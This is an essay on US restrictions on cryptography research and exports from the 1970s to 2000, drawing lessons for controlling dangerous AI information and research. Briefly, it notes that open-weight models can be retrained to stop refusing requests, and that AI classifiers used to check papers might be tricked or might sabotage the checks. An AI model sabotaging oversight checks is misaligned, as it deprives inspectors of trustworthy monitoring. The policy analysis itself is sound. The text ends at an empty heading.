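# Lessons from restrictions on cryptography for controlling dangerous AI information

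## What governments restricted in cryptography, and why

Cryptography transforms messages so that only someone with the right secret can read them. Until the 1970s, almost the only people who used it in the United States were soldiers, diplomats and intelligence officers. From the Second World War to 2000, the American government and its allies tried to limit who could study, publish, sell or export strong cryptography. This history is relevant to whether governments and companies can keep dangerous knowledge about artificial intelligence (AI) from spreading, and what the downsides of trying would be.

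### Ciphers and keys

Encryption transforms a message by a rule that depends on a secret number, called the key. Anyone who has the key can decrypt the message. A simple cipher moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. With a key of 3, ATTACK becomes DWWDFN, and a friend who knows the key decrypts it by moving each letter back three places. An eavesdropper who knows the method but not the key can try all 25 possible keys by hand in a few minutes.

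Cryptographers call trying every key a brute-force attack, and the usual defence is to have too many keys to try. They measure a key's length in bits. Each bit is a 0 or a 1, so every extra bit doubles the number of possible keys. There are about 1.1 trillion 40-bit keys and about 72 quadrillion 56-bit keys, while the number of 128-bit keys is 39 digits long. A machine that tests a billion keys a second would get through all the 40-bit keys in under twenty minutes and all the 56-bit keys in a little over two years. For 128 bits it would need around ten thousand billion billion years. Officials and companies bargained over key lengths for a quarter of a century.

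The historian David Kahn (1979) noted in *Cryptology Goes Public* that doubling a cipher machine's capacity appears to square the number of trials a codebreaker must make, so the codemaker can always stay ahead. Codebreakers succeed mostly because of a flaw in the cipher, a careless operator, or a key that someone made short.

With ordinary ciphers, both parties need the same key, and somebody has to deliver it safely before they can exchange encrypted messages. In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way to avoid delivering a secret key, called public-key cryptography. Each user has a pair of related keys and can publish the one that encrypts messages, because only the matching private key can decrypt them.

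The best-known public-key system is RSA, named after its inventors, Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman. In a toy example, a bank picks two prime numbers, 3 and 11, multiplies them to get 33, and publishes 33 and a second number, 3. To send the bank the number 4, a customer raises it to the power 3, which gives 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The bank raises 31 to the power of its private key, 7, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, the customer's original number.

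The bank used the two primes, 3 and 11, to work out its private key, 7. It chose 7 because 3 × 7 is 21, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by (3 − 1) × (11 − 1), or 20. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can find the 7 in the same way. Splitting 33 is easy, but in the 1970s nobody outside government knew a practical way to split the product of two primes of a hundred digits or more.

### One agency with two jobs

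President Truman created the National Security Agency (NSA) in 1952 by a top-secret memorandum. Its main work was signals intelligence, which means intercepting and decrypting other parties' communications, but it also had to keep the American government's own communications safe. These jobs are compatible while each side builds its own cipher machines in secret. They conflict once a good cipher is sold openly, because a foreign ministry whose telegrams the NSA has been reading can then buy the same protection as an American bank.

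Governments saw the value of interception in the Second World War. Allied codebreakers read orders to German submarines, and the Royal Navy steered convoys around the submarines. The codebreakers also read the reports that Japan's ambassador in Berlin sent home about his talks with Hitler. Kahn described a conference in 1978 at which a German cryptographer, who had assured his admiral throughout the war that the Enigma machine was safe, asked why the Allies had not won sooner if they could read everything. An American historian answered that they had won sooner than they would have without the codebreaking. The Allies kept their success secret for nearly thirty years because a government that learns its cipher is broken may change it.

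By the 1970s the case for protecting communications had also grown strong. American long-distance calls travelled by microwave between hilltop towers, and a study for the White House estimated that equipment to intercept them cost about $60,000. According to news stories that Kahn cited, the Soviet Union was monitoring 100,000 calls a year in the Washington area alone. Banks worried that a thief might tap the wire between a cash machine and the bank's central computer and trick the machine into paying out all its cash, which averaged $20,000.

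Both aims were at stake in the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher that IBM developed and the government adopted in 1977 for its unclassified data. *American Cryptology during the Cold War, 1945-1989* (Johnson, 1998), a declassified in-house NSA history, reports that NSA officials disagreed about whether to help at all. Helping could make interception harder, because a competent public standard might spread to Third World governments, drug traffickers and terrorists. The argument for helping was the recent discovery of how much the Soviets were collecting from American telephones.

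After deciding to take part, NSA officials asked whether a cipher could be strong enough to defeat everything except massive brute force, yet weak enough to yield to some very expensive attack. They helped IBM strengthen the cipher's internal substitution tables but pressed the company to cut the key from 64 bits to 48. The two sides compromised on 56 bits, which allowed 256 times as many possible keys as the NSA had wanted and 1/256 as many as IBM had proposed. (The National Research Council's *A Brief History of Cryptography Policy* (1996) measures the cut from an earlier 128-bit IBM version.) Kahn had suspected such a bureaucratic compromise in 1979, and the NSA's own historian largely confirmed his suspicion.

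Allied governments also disagreed over how strong encryption should be. In the 1980s, during talks on the European mobile-phone standard, the British proposed a 48-bit key. Thomas Haug, one of the negotiators, later recalled a British delegate telling him that the aim was to make eavesdropping easier. The West Germans, who had East German eavesdroppers just over the border, wanted stronger encryption.

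Public research sharpened the conflict because nobody could aim it. A bank's engineers and a foreign ministry's could read the same paper.

### The official case for controls

In January 1979, Admiral Bobby Inman, director of the NSA since July 1977, gave the first public speech by anyone in that post. He warned that "unrestrained public discussion of cryptologic matters" would seriously damage the government's ability to gather signals intelligence and protect its secrets.

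*Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982), written for the National Academy of Sciences, gives three reasons for the restrictions. Foreign governments might adopt published ciphers that the NSA would have difficulty breaking. They might also learn from published attacks that their existing ciphers were weak. Finally, an academic might accidentally discover principles used in American cipher machines and publish them.

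That last danger was greater because cipher machines stayed in use for decades. *COMSEC/SIGINT Relations*, a talk by the NSA official David Boak (1979) printed in the agency's internal magazine, gives the example of the KL-7. Its design was settled in 1948, the government fielded some 25,000 copies from 1954, and the agency meant to keep it in use until 1983. Officials expected its last messages to stay secret for another five to ten years. A theoretical advance in the open literature could have made the machine insecure sooner, and replacing tens of thousands of machines is slow.

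Inman argued that domestic restrictions should cover only a central core of critical information, and he told his audience that halting outside research would be a disservice to everyone. Under his proposal, the government would bear the burden of proof, a court would review restrictions, and anyone who lost money because of them would be compensated. He also said that he could not go into detail without exposing the secrets at issue, so his listeners had to take the size of the danger on trust.

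There was reason to doubt that it was as large as he feared, because governments did not always react to a warning. Kahn pointed out that Japan kept its principal diplomatic cipher in 1941 despite an unequivocal report that the United States had broken it, and that several countries kept theirs after two NSA defectors in Moscow named them in 1960 as countries whose codes had been broken. Kahn granted that more cautious governments do change their systems when they suspect a break.

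Some of Inman's own staff were less worried than he was. When asked about the surge of public cryptography, Boak said he was "not overly concerned" and that some colleagues had overreacted. He expected signals intelligence to become harder and to need more people and other resources to sustain the same level of success. Boak worked on the protection side of the agency, so he had little at stake, but he reported that most of his friends in signals intelligence now agreed that public cryptography would not be the end of the world.

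G Group, one of the codebreaking divisions, objected to a public campaign for a different reason. Johnson recorded that its members advised doing nothing, because any open debate would itself alert foreign governments and might prompt them to buy better machines. So the insiders agreed that public research would do them some harm, but disagreed about how much and about whether asking for controls would make it worse.

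The economy's growing dependence on electronic communications provided the most awkward argument against restricting cryptography, because that argument was also based on national security. Wallerstein observed that foreign agents might cause economic chaos if they could alter financial data, and that powerful commercial encryption was one defence. Too much secrecy about research could therefore harm the national security it was meant to protect.

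### The forms of control

No law gave the NSA general authority over ciphers that private people invented. By contrast, the National Research Council explained that under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, nuclear weapons design data are secret from the moment they are created, even when a private scientist produces them without government money. To restrict cryptography, officials had to rely on several narrower powers, each of which applied at a different stage.

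- Classification kept the government's own cipher work out of the open literature and made disclosing it a crime.
- A secrecy order, issued through the Patent Office, forbade an inventor to disclose an invention, so it reached only people who had applied for a patent.
- Through review of grants and papers, NSA staff could examine proposals for federal research money and, later, carry out prepublication review of papers that authors chose to submit.
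- Export licensing put cipher equipment and unpublished technical data on the same list as guns and warships, and required the State Department's permission to send them abroad.
- By influencing technical standards, the NSA could affect the strength of the ciphers that government agencies and their suppliers bought.
- Under key escrow, a third party would keep a copy of each user's key so that the authorities could decrypt.

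The controls did not all arrive at once, and officials often reached for a new one when an older one failed to hold.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 1939–45 | Allied codebreakers read large parts of German and Japanese secret traffic. |
| 1949 | The Export Control Act gives the US executive broad power to license goods and technical data. Western governments form a committee, CoCom, to coordinate their controls. |
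| 1952 | Truman signs the Invention Secrecy Act, which allows secrecy orders in peacetime, and creates the NSA. |
| 1973 | The National Bureau of Standards asks industry to propose a civilian cipher. |
| 1976 | Diffie and Hellman publish the idea of public-key cryptography. |
| 1977 | DES becomes a federal standard. An NSA employee warns an engineers' society that papers at its symposium may break export law. |
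| 1978 | The government lifts two secrecy orders on civilian encryption devices after public protest. |
| 1979 | Inman makes his public case for controls. |
| Early 1980s | Researchers begin sending papers to the NSA for voluntary review. |
| 1987 | The Computer Security Act gives responsibility for civilian standards to the Commerce Department's standards institute. |
| 1991 | Phil Zimmermann's encryption program PGP spreads over the internet. |
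| 1993 | The White House proposes the Clipper chip, a telephone encryption device with key escrow. |
| 1996 | President Clinton moves commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's less strict one. |
| 2000 | The Commerce Department greatly simplifies exports of commercial and open-source encryption software. |

### Two kinds of AI information

Any comparison with AI must first identify which information someone wants to restrict. Dangerous-capability information is knowledge that materially helps someone cause serious harm, and with AI it comes in two quite different forms.

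Some dangerous AI information concerns how to build a powerful system. It includes research papers, training code, and model weights, which are the learned numbers that combine with a model's architecture to make a working AI model. A government that wants to restrict this information has to target laboratories, journals, employees and files crossing borders, much as American officials targeted cryptographers and their software.

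The rest is information that a finished system supplies, such as an answer to a user who asks how to culture a pathogen, or a flaw the system discovers in a widely used cipher. The company running the system can train it to refuse, filter its answers or choose its customers, and can tighten those rules later if they prove too loose, whereas nobody can recall a published paper. When the system discovers something dangerous, the company must also decide whom to tell and how long to keep quiet, a problem the NSA's codebreakers would have recognised.

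An open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and run, combines the two forms. Anyone who has the weights can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and the original developer then can't control what it answers.

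## Reviewing research before publication

Much of the knowledge of how to build AI systems spreads through research papers, as knowledge of cryptography did in the 1970s. Between 1975 and 1982, American officials tried to control cryptographic research at almost every stage: when researchers asked for funding, inventors applied for patents, conferences announced their speakers, and authors submitted manuscripts to journals. They ended up with a voluntary system whose advice authors could ignore.

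### A letter to the engineers

In July 1977 J. A. Meyer, a member of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), wrote to its headquarters and gave only his home address. He warned that IEEE groups had been "publishing and exporting" articles on encryption, a field that the arms export regulations covered, and that the institute and its authors might face prosecution. Corrigan-Gibbs (2014), in a history of the dispute for *Stanford Magazine*, says that Meyer listed the journal issues containing Martin Hellman's articles but did not name Hellman. Reporters at *Science* soon discovered that Meyer worked for the NSA.

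Hellman and two of his students, Ralph Merkle and Steve Pohlig, were due to present new work at an IEEE symposium at Cornell University on 10 October. Hellman had already asked NSA staff which topics he should avoid, and they had refused to tell him. He then consulted Stanford's lawyer, John Schwartz, who concluded that publishing was legal but that the arms export law left some room for doubt. Hellman recalled Schwartz adding that Stanford would defend him if he were prosecuted but couldn't pay his fine or go to jail for him.

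Schwartz advised against letting the students speak. They weren't Stanford employees, so the university might struggle to justify paying their legal bills, and a long court case would do more damage to a young researcher than to a tenured professor. Merkle and Pohlig wanted to speak anyway, but after talking to their families, they stood on stage while Hellman presented their papers. The government took no action.

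The Senate Intelligence Committee later found that Meyer had written on his own initiative. It also found that the regulations were so vague that the uncertainty itself discouraged scholarly work. That seems right. A private letter with no legal force kept two students from presenting their own research, yet it didn't keep any of the research secret. (In May 1978 Justice Department lawyers concluded that using the arms rules to block such papers was unconstitutional, a question that belongs to a later section.)

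### Secrecy orders on two inventions

Patent law gave officials a firmer legal basis for secrecy. If the head of a defence agency believed that disclosing an invention would harm national security, the Patent Office had to issue a secrecy order and could not lift it until the agency agreed. The House Committee on Government Operations' *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) reports that there were more than 41,000 requests for such orders over forty years and that no court had ever reviewed whether an order was justified. Most orders applied to people already working within the classification system. In 1979, 200 of the 243 new orders covered applications that already had classification markings when they arrived.

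On 21 April 1978, George Davida, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, received a secrecy order on a cipher device for protecting computers. If he described the device to anyone except federal agents, he risked two years in prison and a $10,000 fine. The order included no reason, end date or procedure for appeal.

Davida also had to report the names of everyone to whom he had sent his technical report. He told Congress that the department secretary might have mailed it to anyone who asked, and that he had put some of the material in a grant proposal. He had first heard of the order by telephone, while several students in his office listened. His university protested, newspapers covered the story, and the Patent Office withdrew the order in June. Admiral Inman called the order a bureaucratic error because the material had already appeared in the open literature.

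At about the same time, the NSA obtained a secrecy order on a voice scrambler that Carl Nicolai and three partners had developed in a Seattle garage. According to Reason's *Data Privacy*, a 1981 magazine article very critical of the NSA, they planned to sell it for $200, when comparable devices cost several thousand dollars. NSA reviewers disagreed about whether it was dangerous, and Inman decided to err on the side of national security. The agency's lawyer told the inventors that the reasons for the order were classified.

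The Patent Office withdrew this order too, in October 1978, after the inventors went to the press. They had only days left to apply for foreign patents and could afford to file only in Canada. They had spent $33,000 developing the scrambler, and by 1981 they had spent another $30,000 on lawyers. Inman complained to Congress that the dispute had given the inventors free advertising, since customers would want whatever the NSA had tried to suppress.

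Inventors could also avoid secrecy orders by publishing their ideas or keeping them secret. Inman said that there would have been no question of an order if Davida had published in an academic journal instead of seeking a patent. Nicolai's group hid the design of its next product, a pocket-sized encryption device. The group never applied for a patent, and it removed the identifying numbers from the components and set them in epoxy so that competitors couldn't easily copy the device.

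### The dispute over grants

Many academics who never applied for a patent got funding from the National Science Foundation (NSF). In 1975 a researcher with ties to both the NSF and the NSA told Fred Weingarten, an NSF official, that only the NSA could legally fund cryptography. Weingarten held up new grants while he checked, but neither agency's lawyers knew of any such law.

Two NSA officials, David Boak and Cecil Corry, visited Weingarten in April 1977. They suggested that a presidential directive gave the NSA control of the field, and Weingarten replied that he had already looked into it. He agreed to send them proposals for comment but ruled out secret reviews of the kind "Don't support this but I can't tell you why." Corry then thanked the NSF for its help in considering the "security implications" of grants, but Weingarten's division director told his own superiors that he had not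 agreed to this.

NSA reviewers approved the most important proposal, an application from Ronald Rivest, who later used the money to develop RSA. According to an internal NSA history quoted by Corrigan-Gibbs, the application's wording "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat." This was hardly the reviewers' fault, because anyone reading a proposal has to guess what the researcher will discover, and often the researcher doesn't know either.

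A public fight broke out in August 1980 over new proposals from Rivest and his colleague Leonard Adleman. According to Wallerstein, Inman had written to the NSF that the probable results would seriously harm national security if published, and had suggested that the two men talk to the NSA about funding. On 14 August an NSF official called Adleman to say that the foundation would not pay for parts of his project. Adleman asked why and was told it was an "interagency matter". The next day Inman called him to offer NSA money.

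Adleman refused the NSA's funding because he suspected that if the agency wanted to classify his work and he objected, he would lose the money without a hearing. Rivest worried about how broadly cryptography would be defined. Adleman studied what makes a computation hard or easy, a basic question of computer science, and if that counted as cryptography, much else might too.

The NSF eventually funded both men, with conditions. Adleman's award, approved in December 1980, required him to report any results that might need classifying and to hold back publication for up to sixty days while officials decided. If they classified the work, he had to help them secure all his notes. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Rivest's employer, rejected this wording. MIT already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment, and it considered that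 sufficient. Rivest received his grant in September 1981, after MIT and the NSF had negotiated a different clause.

The NSA could comment on NSF proposals but could not veto them. It also began its own unclassified grants programme, which an NSF director had suggested in 1978 as a way to avoid this sort of quarrel. The NSA probably had more influence over military research funding. The internal history records that Inman secured a commitment from the Office of Naval Research to coordinate its grants with the NSA. Funding agencies often don't explain their rejections, so it is hard to tell how much difference this made.

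### The voluntary system

Inman had asked an internal panel what to do about publication, and it gave him three options: do nothing, seek a new law, or try voluntary cooperation. He first sought a law modelled on the one that controls nuclear secrets. The internal history calls it "dead on arrival", because Congress and the Carter administration both wanted to reduce the Pentagon's control over trade and research.

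At Inman's request, the American Council on Education, which represents universities, convened the Public Cryptography Study Group in 1980. Its nine members included mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's general counsel. The NSA still hoped to make review compulsory. *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984) describes NSA proposals to make it a crime to publish certain work without a licence. A milder draft from October 1980 would have made submission voluntary but let the NSA ask a court to block publication or to make an author hand over a paper.

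The group's final plan was entirely voluntary. According to Wallerstein, members thought this would make researchers more likely to cooperate. Members also felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed, because they had neither sought nor received security clearances.

Under the plan, the NSA would consult the professional societies and announce which topics it wanted to see. An author with a manuscript on one of these topics would send it to the NSA and a journal at the same time. NSA reviewers would return it promptly with any requests for changes, cuts or delay, and would explain them as far as they could. An author who disagreed could appeal to a committee of five, with two members chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser. Authors could decline to take part or ignore the verdict, and journals could print the paper regardless.

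Davida, the only member who voted against the plan, wrote a minority report opposing any restraint. He argued that nobody could reliably separate basic research from knowledge that applied directly to working cipher systems. He also feared that a voluntary scheme would lead to a compulsory one, and that the NSA would cite the group's report as evidence that it needed more power.

By 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers. Its reviewers saw national security problems in two, and resolved both with the authors to everyone's satisfaction. Pierce nevertheless judged the system a failure, and repeated another writer's verdict that researchers had "all but officially ignored" it. "Ignored" looks too strong, since 46 papers is a lot for a field that published fewer than 100 a year. But authors who were determined to publish had little reason to submit, and two amicable settlements don't show how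 the system would have handled a serious disagreement.

NSA officials themselves worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, would slip through review and do serious damage, and that this would become more likely as more researchers entered the field. They also disliked reviewing papers at the same time as journals did, since a journal might be ready to print before the NSA had finished. They had good reason to worry about speed. When *Scientific American* described RSA in August 1977, the inventors offered a technical report to anyone who sent a stamped envelope, and 7,000 people asked for it.

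### How it ended

Authors and the NSA used the system for about a decade. Inman recalled that it then "fell apart" because the uses of cryptography had multiplied. Corrigan-Gibbs argues that by then NSA officials had turned to research funding and technical standards, where they had more control and needed less public support.

Inman also told him that the damage had been smaller than he had feared. Foreign governments and companies were slow to adopt the new ciphers, so less foreign traffic became unreadable than the NSA had projected. "You had a supply but no demand for it," he said. Hellman pointed out that even people who use strong encryption make mistakes, such as choosing bad keys, that an intelligence agency can exploit. The voluntary reviews can explain little of this, since they led to objections to only two of the first 46 papers. But Inman's account is one official's recollection,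 and the evidence that would test it is mostly secret.

Inman said that, with hindsight, he would have been more interested in how quickly researchers could make good encryption available to protect companies as well as the government. He cited the theft of design data for the F-35 fighter as an example of the harm weak commercial security can do. He had therefore come to agree with much of what Hellman argued in 1977.

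Hellman said he would still have done most of what he did, but that in the heat of the dispute he had followed his ego instead of working out what was right. He realised this while watching a documentary in which Manhattan Project scientists tried to explain why they had kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat. He thought his own research could have been something just as dangerous. This is a reason not to draw too much comfort from cryptography. The researchers guessed well about the risks, but they also had a strong interest in publishing.

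### Would the same system work for AI?

Wallerstein listed three features of cryptography that anyone copying the system would have to consider. The field was tiny, with a few dozen researchers, most of whom worked together, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The NSA was technically competent and used cryptography itself. Very few papers caused a problem. He added that these conditions did not hold in other areas of science and technology.

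AI research is a far bigger field than cryptography research was in 1982. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) estimates that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers and that about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. OpenAI's announcement of GPT-5 lists 470 contributors. If one in ten conference attendees wrote one paper a year, a reviewer would receive 7,000 papers a year, at least seventy times as many as in 1982.

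The same authors think that a much smaller group, probably numbering in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. They cite the head of an Amazon research lab, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people to build a frontier model with a huge budget. An agency could keep track of 150 people, but they work for companies that can keep their best methods to themselves, so reviewing papers would mostly affect other researchers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, suggests that if the leading groups neither publish nor leak, outsiders will know only what the open-source community knows, perhaps several months behind the frontier.

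Competent reviewers are also harder to find for AI than for cryptography. The NSA made and broke ciphers itself, so its staff could often recognise a dangerous result. Private companies build the strongest AI systems, and their employees, who have the relevant expertise, would be among the people under review. Scher suggests that AI classifiers could check papers and code quickly without showing trade secrets to human inspectors. The inspectors would then have to make sure that nobody could trick the classifiers and that the classifiers did not sabotage the checks. Scher acknowledges that the later effects of research are inherently hard to predict. That difficulty defeated the reviewers of Rivest's first proposal, and automation would not remove it.

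The biggest difference between cryptography and AI is the number of papers that would cause a problem. Few did in cryptography, but in AI the number depends on the danger. Officials might object to only a handful of papers if they wanted to stop the publication of instructions for a particular weapon, but they would object to much of the field's ordinary work if they wanted to slow the growth of general AI capabilities. Researchers constantly look for ways to train better models with less computing power.

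These improvements add up. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. One invention, the transformer architecture behind today's language models, accounted for a factor of about seven. So AI has major breakthroughs too, but a reviewer who stopped every one would still let through the small advances that steadily accumulate.

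### A treaty to restrict AI research

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California take this problem seriously in a draft treaty they published in November 2025. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until people can do it safely. They expect this might take decades.

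Under the treaty, the United States and China would lead a coalition that banned training any model using more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need approval and monitoring. Governments would also find and monitor every cluster of AI chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

The paper describes restricting research as "controversial and normally a bad idea", but includes it because limits on computing power would not last without it. If the computation needed falls to a third each year, then after five years a developer could match a model that originally took 10²⁴ operations with about 4 × 10²¹, which is below the level anyone would be monitoring.

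An international office would decide which research was prohibited and which was "controlled", meaning that inspectors would monitor it. The restricted topics would include better ways to train general-purpose systems, ways to spread training over many small sites, and better AI chips. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research, and each would have to punish people who carried it out. Work on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain unrestricted. To check compliance, inspectors would interview researchers, track where they worked and station auditors inside high-risk organisations.

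The precedents cited for the treaty include the arms export regulations and the Invention Secrecy Act, but both are weaker precedents for controlling research than they look. Hellman presented his students' papers despite the regulations, and the government rescinded the secrecy orders on Davida and Nicolai within months. The treaty would come with real penalties and international inspections, so it would be closer to nuclear secrecy than to anything the NSA imposed on cryptographers.

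Of the three features Wallerstein identified, the proposed treaty relies most openly on a small field. The proposal argues that inspectors could check compliance because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. The treaty needs a competent reviewer just as much, because the international office would have to draw the line between permitted and prohibited work and redraw it as the science changed. It would not need problem papers to be rare, since it would forbid whole lines of research rather than individual results. But the office would still need borderline cases to be uncommon, and Davida's objection applies directly, because a better training method for a drug-discovery model may also be better for every other kind of model.

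Scher later listed 28 ways to check that people are obeying such a ban. One is reviewing papers before publication, but his rough order of priority puts it only eighth among the twelve measures for organisations that have declared themselves to inspectors. Catching secret projects would depend more on whistleblowers and intelligence gathering, since the people running them would be unlikely to submit their papers for review.

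Such a project might also be small. Scher cites an analysis of the methods behind two leading models, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with less computing power than eight H100s provide. He knows of no way to find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a group trying to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips and become easier to detect. He also guesses that making the research illegal would cut effort on it to between 1% and 10% of its former level, though he calls the figure speculative.

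He also warns that governments could use these powers for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. Governments might not submit to the powers themselves. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, points out that a state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centres may well keep them out of its classified research programmes.

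Both papers describe a further problem that the NSA never had. If AI systems take over most AI research, knowing who the few thousand experts are will be much less useful. A secret project would need only chips and a capable model, and copying a model is far easier than training a scientist. One advantage, according to Scher, is that closely monitoring AI systems raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people.

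## Licensing the export of encryption software

The voluntary reviews gave the NSA little power over what academics published, but it had far more power over companies. Most people who wanted encryption had to get it in a finished product, and American firms made more than half of the world's information technology sales. A firm that wanted to sell encryption abroad needed a licence, and officials could refuse one until the firm weakened the encryption.

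### How the licences worked

The State Department ran the munitions list, which covered encryption as well as weapons. The Commerce Department ran a less restrictive list for goods with both civilian and military uses. The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter of a report by an expert committee, explains why it mattered which list covered a product. Each munitions export needed the State Department's approval. The department had no deadline and could refuse on grounds as broad as the national interest, and no court could review its decision. The Commerce Department had 120 days to decide, could refuse only for specific reasons, and had to consider whether foreign firms already sold something equivalent.

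Until 1983 every export of cryptography needed its own licence. Officials then began to loosen the rules for some categories. Banks could have encryption of any strength for money transactions, because the government wanted the world's financial system to be secure. Products that only checked a user's identity, or whether someone had altered a message, moved to the Commerce list. Mass-market programs with 40-bit keys also moved there from 1992, under a deal with the software industry. American companies could usually get licences to use stronger encryption, often the 56-bit DES, in their own foreign offices.

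The committee looked for an analysis justifying the 40-bit figure and found none. It thought the number was probably a political compromise. To show that a program complied, its maker encrypted test data with a key from the State Department and sent back the result. A program that passed moved to the Commerce list, but usually only in its compiled form, which is hard to alter. The source code, which programmers write and can easily change, generally stayed on the munitions list.

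These rules were easier to apply to physical shipments than to the internet. If a programmer put encryption software on an American server and someone in France downloaded it, either the upload or the download might count as the export, and the committee could not find any official document that said which. In a 1994 letter to a lawyer, the State Department suggested two ways to stay within the law. The owner of the server could block foreign users, or could keep the software in a directory whose name changed every few minutes and display the current name beside a notice that the software was for Americans and Canadians only. Under the department's own regulations, such letters did not bind the department. Later Commerce Department rules treated posting the code online as an export unless the person posting it screened downloads.

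After talking to senior officials, the committee concluded that they wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption and did not expect to hold it back for ever. It also concluded that intelligence officials accepted that signals intelligence would decline in the long run. Licensing also let the government monitor and influence commercial products, because any company that wanted to export one had to explain how it worked.

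### Why a company might ship one weak version

Microsoft's Windows NT 4, an operating system for business computers, shows how a company could meet the rules and still leave its American customers with weak encryption. Microsoft designed the system with a socket where users could plug in a separate cryptography module. The State Department and the NSA claimed control over any product with such a socket, even if it contained no cryptography, and generally refused to license such products. *Policy Options for the Future* (1996), another chapter of the committee's report, explains that they feared American firms would spread the sockets around the world and a foreign firm would then sell a strong module to fit them.

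Microsoft proposed an arrangement that relied on certified modules, and the government agreed to put it on the Commerce list. The company then shipped Windows NT 4 worldwide with a 40-bit module. Americans could replace that module with a stronger one, but the committee expected many would not.

Writing a second version with longer keys would have cost Microsoft fairly little. The National Research Council committee found that most of the expense came later, from marketing, manufacturing, supporting and maintaining both versions. Some programs ran on 50 kinds of computer, and a second version doubled the work on each. About half of American firms' sales were abroad, so a strong version would have had to recover its costs from domestic sales alone.

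Companies also struggled to predict what officials would approve. NSA staff would discuss a design early on, but generally would not promise a licence for a product that didn't yet exist. If they refused a licence, the reasons might be classified. One company asked for permission to use its own software to communicate with its foreign offices. Its government contacts told it that approval would be a formality, but it was still waiting more than a year later. Another company removed all the cryptography from a product, including the identity checks that the rules exempted.

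Netscape kept two versions of its web browser. The version anyone could download had 40-bit encryption, which a French researcher broke in eight days in 1995, while the boxed version sold in American and Canadian shops had 128-bit encryption. Far more Americans used the download because it was easier to get. The export rules therefore weakened the encryption Americans used, even though no law limited its strength inside the United States. The FBI told the committee that the controls might well have slowed the spread of encryption products at home.

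### The PGP investigation

Software companies obeyed the rules because they had businesses to protect. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Boulder, Colorado, was giving his software away.

In 1991 the Senate was considering a bill with a non-binding clause that urged makers of communications systems to give the government a way to read users' messages. Zimmermann feared that strong encryption would soon be illegal. He missed five mortgage payments while rushing to finish PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a program that encrypted email with public-key cryptography.

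Zimmermann (2001), in *PGP Marks 10th Anniversary*, recalled sending the program to two friends that June so they could put it online. At his request, one of them marked it "US only" when posting it to Usenet, an international network of discussion groups. Zimmermann thought this label controlled where the network sent the program, but it was only advisory. Volunteers around the world began improving PGP, and in September 1992 they and Zimmermann released a second version in about ten languages.

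The US Customs Service then began a criminal investigation into whether Zimmermann had broken the arms export regulations. In *Declaration of Philip R. Zimmermann*, a 1996 statement for another programmer's lawsuit, he said that customs officers detained him at an airport near Washington in November 1994 and questioned him without his lawyer.

The State Department cleared one printed book that contained encryption source code for export. Zimmermann (1995), in *Author's preface to the book*, pointed out that it would be politically difficult to ban the export of something that anyone could find in a public library. But when an engineer named Phil Karn asked to export essentially the same code on a floppy disk, officials called the disk a defence article.

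In March 1995 MIT Press published PGP's complete source code as a $55 book, in a typeface that a scanner could read. The publisher had asked the State Department in January to confirm that the book was exempt, and had written again with a ten-day deadline. It still had no answer when Zimmermann made his court statement. Hortmann (1995), in *new source of PGP sourcecode*, described reconstructing the program at the University of Bremen by scanning the book. The book's foreword warned that exporting it might be illegal, but international book distributors were ignoring the warning.

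Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996. They charged nobody and gave no reasons, according to the official letter and press statement that Zimmermann's lawyer passed on in *Dubois' email announcement of the investigations end*. In a newspaper interview that McCullagh (1996) posted to a mailing list, the prosecutor in charge warned against concluding that "the Internet is now free for export". Because there was no trial, no court decided whether posting PGP had been an export.

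Activists repeated the scanning exercise with PGP 5 in 1997. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reported that they bought the source code in twelve volumes totaling 6,000 pages and took it to Norway. According to a mailing-list post by Antonomasia (1997) in *Text Formatting in Literary Works*, about 80 volunteers proofread the scans. Before they finished, someone put an electronic copy on a server in the Netherlands, presumably illegally.

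The PGP case suggests that governments can license selling much more easily than copying. A company that breaks the rules risks its business, so it waits for permission. But once a free program has crossed the border, people abroad can keep copying it without needing anything from the American government. Prosecuting the author may also backfire. In *PGP Marks 30th Anniversary*, Zimmermann (2021) said the investigation made PGP more popular. The secrecy order similarly drew attention to the Seattle inventors' scrambler.

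But PGP's spread abroad probably did less damage to signals intelligence than the number of copies suggests. The committee observed that people used free, stand-alone encryption programs less because they were less convenient than encryption built into ordinary software. Large companies were also unlikely to rely on software without a reputable seller. Robert Morris, a retired NSA official, told Zimmermann in 2004 that the agency had been particularly worried about the source code, because it would teach many people to write strong public-key software themselves.

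### Why the rules gave way

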